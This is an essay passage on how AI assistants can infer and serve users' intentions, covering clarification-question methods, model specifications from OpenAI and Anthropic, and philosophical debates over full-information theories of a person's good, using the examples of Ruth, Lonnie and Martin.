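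STaR-GATE often asked too much. When one user only wanted a paragraph improved, it asked which aspects of the user's background, interests or "social life" would make the paragraph more engaging. CollabLLM often asked too little, and background information sometimes made this worse. Without such information, it asked a student who wanted advice about putting off maths homework what was causing the loss of focus. When the researchers added that the student was depressed and had to graduate that semester, it offered reassurance and standard productivity tips without asking what the obstacle was.

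These cases illustrate the failures but don't measure how common they are. The researchers wrote the prompts and judged the replies themselves, without involving real users. The two methods date from 2024 and 2025, so the cases reveal little about the latest assistants.

Users often find it easier to choose between alternatives than to answer open questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses such choices to teach robots. After someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, the method works out what the demonstrations left unclear, such as how far to stay from people. The robot then offers two movements that differ in that respect and tells the person what to compare. In simulations, targeting the questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few.

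For Ruth, this might mean two letters that differ only in whether they give a reason. But Merker and colleagues assume that the person already has a true preference. If Ruth doesn't, drawing her attention to the reason may make it matter more to her. Ram and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who contributed what, because over repeated exchanges people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

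Users also need to be able to judge what an assistant proposes. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

*p* = σ(κ[Δ*V* − ρ*g*(*d*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Δ*V* is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now, and *d* is how far it departs from that. The function *g* converts this distance into the effort of evaluating the proposal, ρ measures how much that effort puts the user off, and κ measures how decisively they respond. The table uses the paper's own illustration, in which κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, Δ*V* = *d* and *g*(*d*) = *d*². The last column gives the Fisher information, *d*⁴*p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much one answer helps the assistant estimate ρ.

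| Distance of the proposal | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

An assistant optimized only for acceptance would always propose changes of size 1 and learn little about how much the user can take in. The most informative proposal, a change of about size 3, is one the user will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model under mild conditions, and report that planning for it improved results in simulations where evaluation was the main difficulty.

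Their model also explains why a rejection is ambiguous. If Ruth turns down a plan that includes a letter, a budget and three job applications, she may dislike it or may be too tired to read it. But the model treats her preferences as fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where reading the plan changes what she wants. She may also resent having to reject proposals made mainly so the assistant can learn about her.

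Ruth would benefit most from help thinking through her decision if she is undecided. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends pointing out options the user hasn't considered, including intermediate ones, and mentioning possible biases as ones anyone might face. An adviser could ask Ruth whether she has considered shorter hours or another school. But if she has already signed a contract elsewhere, the same questions may sound like disapproval. Jo and colleagues accept that some users won't want this kind of friction. They propose that the assistant show which stage of the task it thinks the user has reached, so that the user can correct it.

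An assistant can also combine these policies by writing a short draft, leaving the date blank, and offering to talk the decision through before she sends anything. The draft might still anchor her, but she would get what she asked for and could decide whether she wanted the conversation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent among the five values that organise the new version. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main passage on this value. According to the passage, models should not follow instructions only literally, aim for immediate approval, or privately decide what someone "really" wants. For example, a model may help a user reflect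 before sending an angry email, but it should not act as though the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make.

That rule would stop an assistant from refusing to write Ruth's letter because it predicts that she will regret it. The new version also allows a model to use information it already has about the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model that compares job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model has to show the user that assumption and let them correct it.

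Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude similar guidance. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, consider the goal behind them, and ask when they are genuinely ambiguous. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help making an essay flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude can voice concerns but should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

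The companies differ more in how they justify this restraint. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If the models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic relies more on Claude's character and judgement, and asks it to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests. Both approaches would allow a draft for Ruth with a gentle question attached. The documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet its standard.

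The case is harder when a user has given instructions about their own future requests. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the Model Spec's example of someone who has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate dessert, the model checks whether they want to make an exception, and orders it if they say yes. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Suppose Ruth had told her assistant, in a calmer week, never to send a resignation on the day of a staff meeting. Under OpenAI's rule, she could override that instruction with a single message on the evening of a meeting. That respects what she wants now, but she gave the earlier instruction with evenings like this one in mind.

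## The advice of a fully informed self

Ruth's instruction never to send a resignation on the day of a staff meeting seems to deserve weight because she was thinking more clearly when she gave it. Some philosophers take this idea much further and hold that what is good for a person is what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. If so, someone trying to serve a confused person could aim to reflect these better-informed wishes instead of their actual ones.

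People can want things that are bad for them and fail to want things that are good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Someone with no wish to try pineapple might love it. But a person's good presumably has some connection with what moves them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why people would care about their own good if it had no such connection. Full-information accounts keep the connection by basing a person's good on their own wishes, corrected for missing information.

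### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant information, while nobody praises, blames or pressures them. Suppose a man avoids dogs because one bit him as a child. His aversion is irrational in Brandt's sense if it would fade as he kept recalling how rarely dogs bite, but if he would still dislike the barking, that dislike is rational.

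In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) drew on Brandt but gave the informed self a different role. A person who knew everything would not need a cinema timetable, but an ordinary person who wants to see a film does. Railton therefore imagined an actual person, A, and an informed version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if A+ would want to want it if A+ were in A's place.

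Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's position. Another traveller, Tad, has the same trouble but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and recovers. Railton says Tad fared better because his wants matched his interests more closely.

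On this account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only responds to those facts. A doctor who knows a few of them can therefore give the same advice. Railton also accepted that things others find repulsive may be in some people's interest. He preferred to criticise such things as immoral or ugly rather than deny that they could be good for anyone.

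### Computing what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a highly intelligent AI system should work out something similar for humankind. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition, meaning what he wants in the deeper sense, is for box B. The system would model Fred's mind, change the model in specified ways, such as by correcting its beliefs, and predict what the changed Fred would choose.

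Some of the changes go beyond giving people more facts. The system would ask what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the decision out of Fred's volition.

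Yudkowsky describes three ways such a prediction can become unreliable. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual Fred, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much Fred's wishes contradict one another. The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. It would first use those wishes to determine what kind of system, if any, people would want.

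The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that Railton was defining a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a method for estimating it. A single case where a definition gives no answer, or a wrong one, can refute it, but a method can make some errors and still give good enough results.

### A monastery or a family

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. He started from the premises that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. In his example, an adviser who has experienced many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as a first kiss. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limitations these accounts remove help shape our capacity to value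 things as we do.

Suppose Martin is 25 and has to choose between entering a monastery and raising a family. Either life would gradually change what he cares about. The table shows how he would rate the two lives, out of 10, after 20 years of each.

| | Monastic life | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| By the standards he would have as a monk | 8 | 4 |
| By the standards he would have as a father | 4 | 8 |

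An informed adviser might live both lives, one after the other. If he starts in the monastery, he rates it 8. By then he is used to silence, so he finds family life noisy and rates it 4. He advises Martin to become a monk. If he starts with the family, he misses his children in the monastery and gives the opposite advice. His advice depends on which life he lives first, even though he experiences both in either case.

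Ice cream tasters have a similar problem, and they deal with it by varying the order of the flavours. Doing this for Martin gives each life an average rating of 6. But half of those ratings are for starting a family after 20 years as a monk, or the reverse, and Martin would start either life at 25, without having lived the other.

Testers also cleanse the palate between flavours. Sobel considered an equivalent in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, then recovers all the memories at the end. If the adviser rates each life 8 while living it, the equal scores don't show that the lives are equally good, because he judged one by a monk's standards and the other by a father's, and he needs a single standard to compare them.

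Suppose he gives the monk's standards a weight of *w* and the father's a weight of 1 − *w*. The monastery scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*, and the family scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. The monastery wins if *w* is above 0.5. If the most recent life influences him slightly more, *w* might be 0.6 when the monastery comes last, and the monastery wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If the family comes last, *w* might be 0.4, and the family wins by the same score. The adviser couldn't work out which weight is correct from more information about either life.

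Railton had noticed that his account might depend on this. He thought we could work out what A+ would want by imagining many small changes in A's beliefs, if the order of the changes didn't affect the result. He called that a big "if".

One reply rejects Sobel's first premise. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's argument, reports that Anton Tupa thought an adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post about ideal advisers, added that living a life can corrupt the person judging it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that craving to count in heroin's favour. He would rather judge an accurate forecast of each life by his current values.

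This works well for the heroin case but less well for Martin's. At 25 he may care little for either prayer or children, so if he judges by his current values, he may undervalue a life that he would come to love. The choice to use his current values as the standard also needs a defence.

Sobel's other objections seem weaker. He suggested that all these lives might drive the adviser mad, or make ordinary life seem so poor by comparison that the adviser would think Martin better off dead. Yudkowsky replied that the adviser should judge a life by how Martin would experience it, not by how far it falls short of the adviser's own.

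### Whether the adviser speaks for Martin

Even a sane adviser with a definite answer might be the wrong person to ask. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman herself has none, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

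Martin's adviser would remember loving children who, from Martin's point of view, don't exist. When the adviser recommends having them, Martin could reasonably ask whether the advice is about Martin's life or comes from a father's loyalty to his family.

*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) replies by counting people's ideals among their motives. If Martin already hopes to become more loving, he has his own reason to listen to a more loving version of himself. This reply wouldn't help with the blunt woman unless she wanted to become more empathetic.

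Rosati also doubted that the adviser is possible. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give someone new tastes, but a life of attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of indifference destroys. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that no stable character remained to prefer one. Norlin objects that this shows such a person is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist. That seems right, but Martin's example doesn't require the adviser to be impossible. Many advisers may be possible, each with a different *w*, and Martin has no obvious reason to let any one of them speak for him.

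### Why correct people's wishes at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If things are good for people because they want them, it isn't clear why anyone should correct those wants first. It makes sense to check the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Anyone who corrects people's wants seems to be assuming that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and that well-informed wants are a way of finding out which.

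Corrected wishes do give more believable answers, but Enoch thought it was ad hoc to choose a theory for its answers. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives another reason for correcting moral views. If an act were wrong for someone merely because they disapproved of it, they could never be mistaken about whether it was wrong, and reflection would be pointless. Enoch could agree and say that people can be mistaken because there is something independent of their views to be mistaken about.

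Sobel, though a critic of full information, gave a better answer in his 2009 paper. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Information makes her desire respond to the real marriage, and no one has to assume that the marriage would be good or bad for her. The people who run a blind tasting can likewise improve it without knowing which flavour ought to win. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

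Sobel's answer works for Lonnie, who is wrong about what milk would do to him. It also limits how far the process may go, since Sobel accepts that the justification weakens when the process can't forecast the options accurately. Telling Martin what monks and fathers do all day makes his desires better informed, but giving him a monk's or a father's standards goes beyond correcting a mistake about the options.

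### Smaller corrections and several advisers

Some philosophers therefore ask for less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately. Norlin suggests that the person know "all she is capable of knowing", which might satisfy Rosati. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what an informed self could reasonably want for someone is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. These versions handle Lonnie's case easily, since he only needs to be told "You're dehydrated, and milk will make it worse". For Martin, they would support a month in the monastery and some evenings looking after a friend's children. He might still be undecided afterwards, but he would be less likely to base his choice on a fantasy.

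Another approach is to consult several informed selves. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating versions of a person who have developed in different ways and letting them vote and trade, as in a parliament. If they simply vote, this doesn't settle Martin's question, because whoever allocates the seats also chooses *w*. Five monks and four fathers would choose the monastery, but replacing one monk with a father would change the choice to the family.

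But the advisers can still agree on a lot. If the monk would rate Martin's present office job 2 and the father would rate it 3, both lives beat the job whatever *w* is. The advisers might also find a better option by trading. If both would rate family life in a small religious community 6.5, it beats both monastic life and ordinary family life for any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6.

Yudkowsky would require less agreement for a warning than for a positive instruction. If both of Martin's possible selves said he would regret taking vows or marrying within a week, that would be a good reason to wait, even though they disagreed about what he should do afterwards. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsidered whether such rules should be built in from the start, since they might make it too hard to replace a poor first design.

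Another safeguard is to require the actual person to accept the process. Yudkowsky wanted people's volition to include only the desires and traits they would want included. He also thought that someone helping another person shouldn't extrapolate beyond what that person would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This partly answers Rosati, because an adviser Martin has chosen has some authority to speak for him.

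However, Martin's acceptance may depend on how someone describes the process, since people form some preferences only when asked about them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers must choose a starting definition and that different choices might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standard. Likewise, any of several forecasts can come true once the person has seen it. Requiring Martin's acceptance can rule out some procedures, but it may leave more than one.

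### Complete information without a single answer

A complete and accurate description of Martin could exist even if all these arguments are correct. It would include how he would rate both lives after living them in either order, with or without amnesia, and that he would prefer the monastery after one sequence and the family after another. But the single life that the informed Martin would choose may be undefined, because "informed" doesn't specify a sequence or a value of *w*.

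A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggested that when equally well-informed selves disagree, the lives may be incomparable. This differs from a tie, in which any small improvement to one life would make it the better one. Suppose a better library adds 0.1 to the monastery's score by both standards. The family still scores higher when *w* is 0.4, by 6.4 to 5.7, and the monastery still scores higher when *w* is 0.6. If nothing determines *w* more precisely than that range, a model that ranks one life above the other adds a preference Martin doesn't have, and a model that calls them equal is also wrong.

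Most advice doesn't need this much detail. A doctor can help Lonnie without knowing how he would feel about becoming a monk, and a friend can warn Martin against staying in his office job without comparing life in a monastery with life in a family. When the comparison matters and no fact about Martin settles it, an adviser can describe both lives and explain that he would probably come to be glad of either. Martin can then commit to one, as Bratman thought people do when several options attract them equally. He will then have an intention that others can reflect, though no informed self could have told them in advance what it would be.
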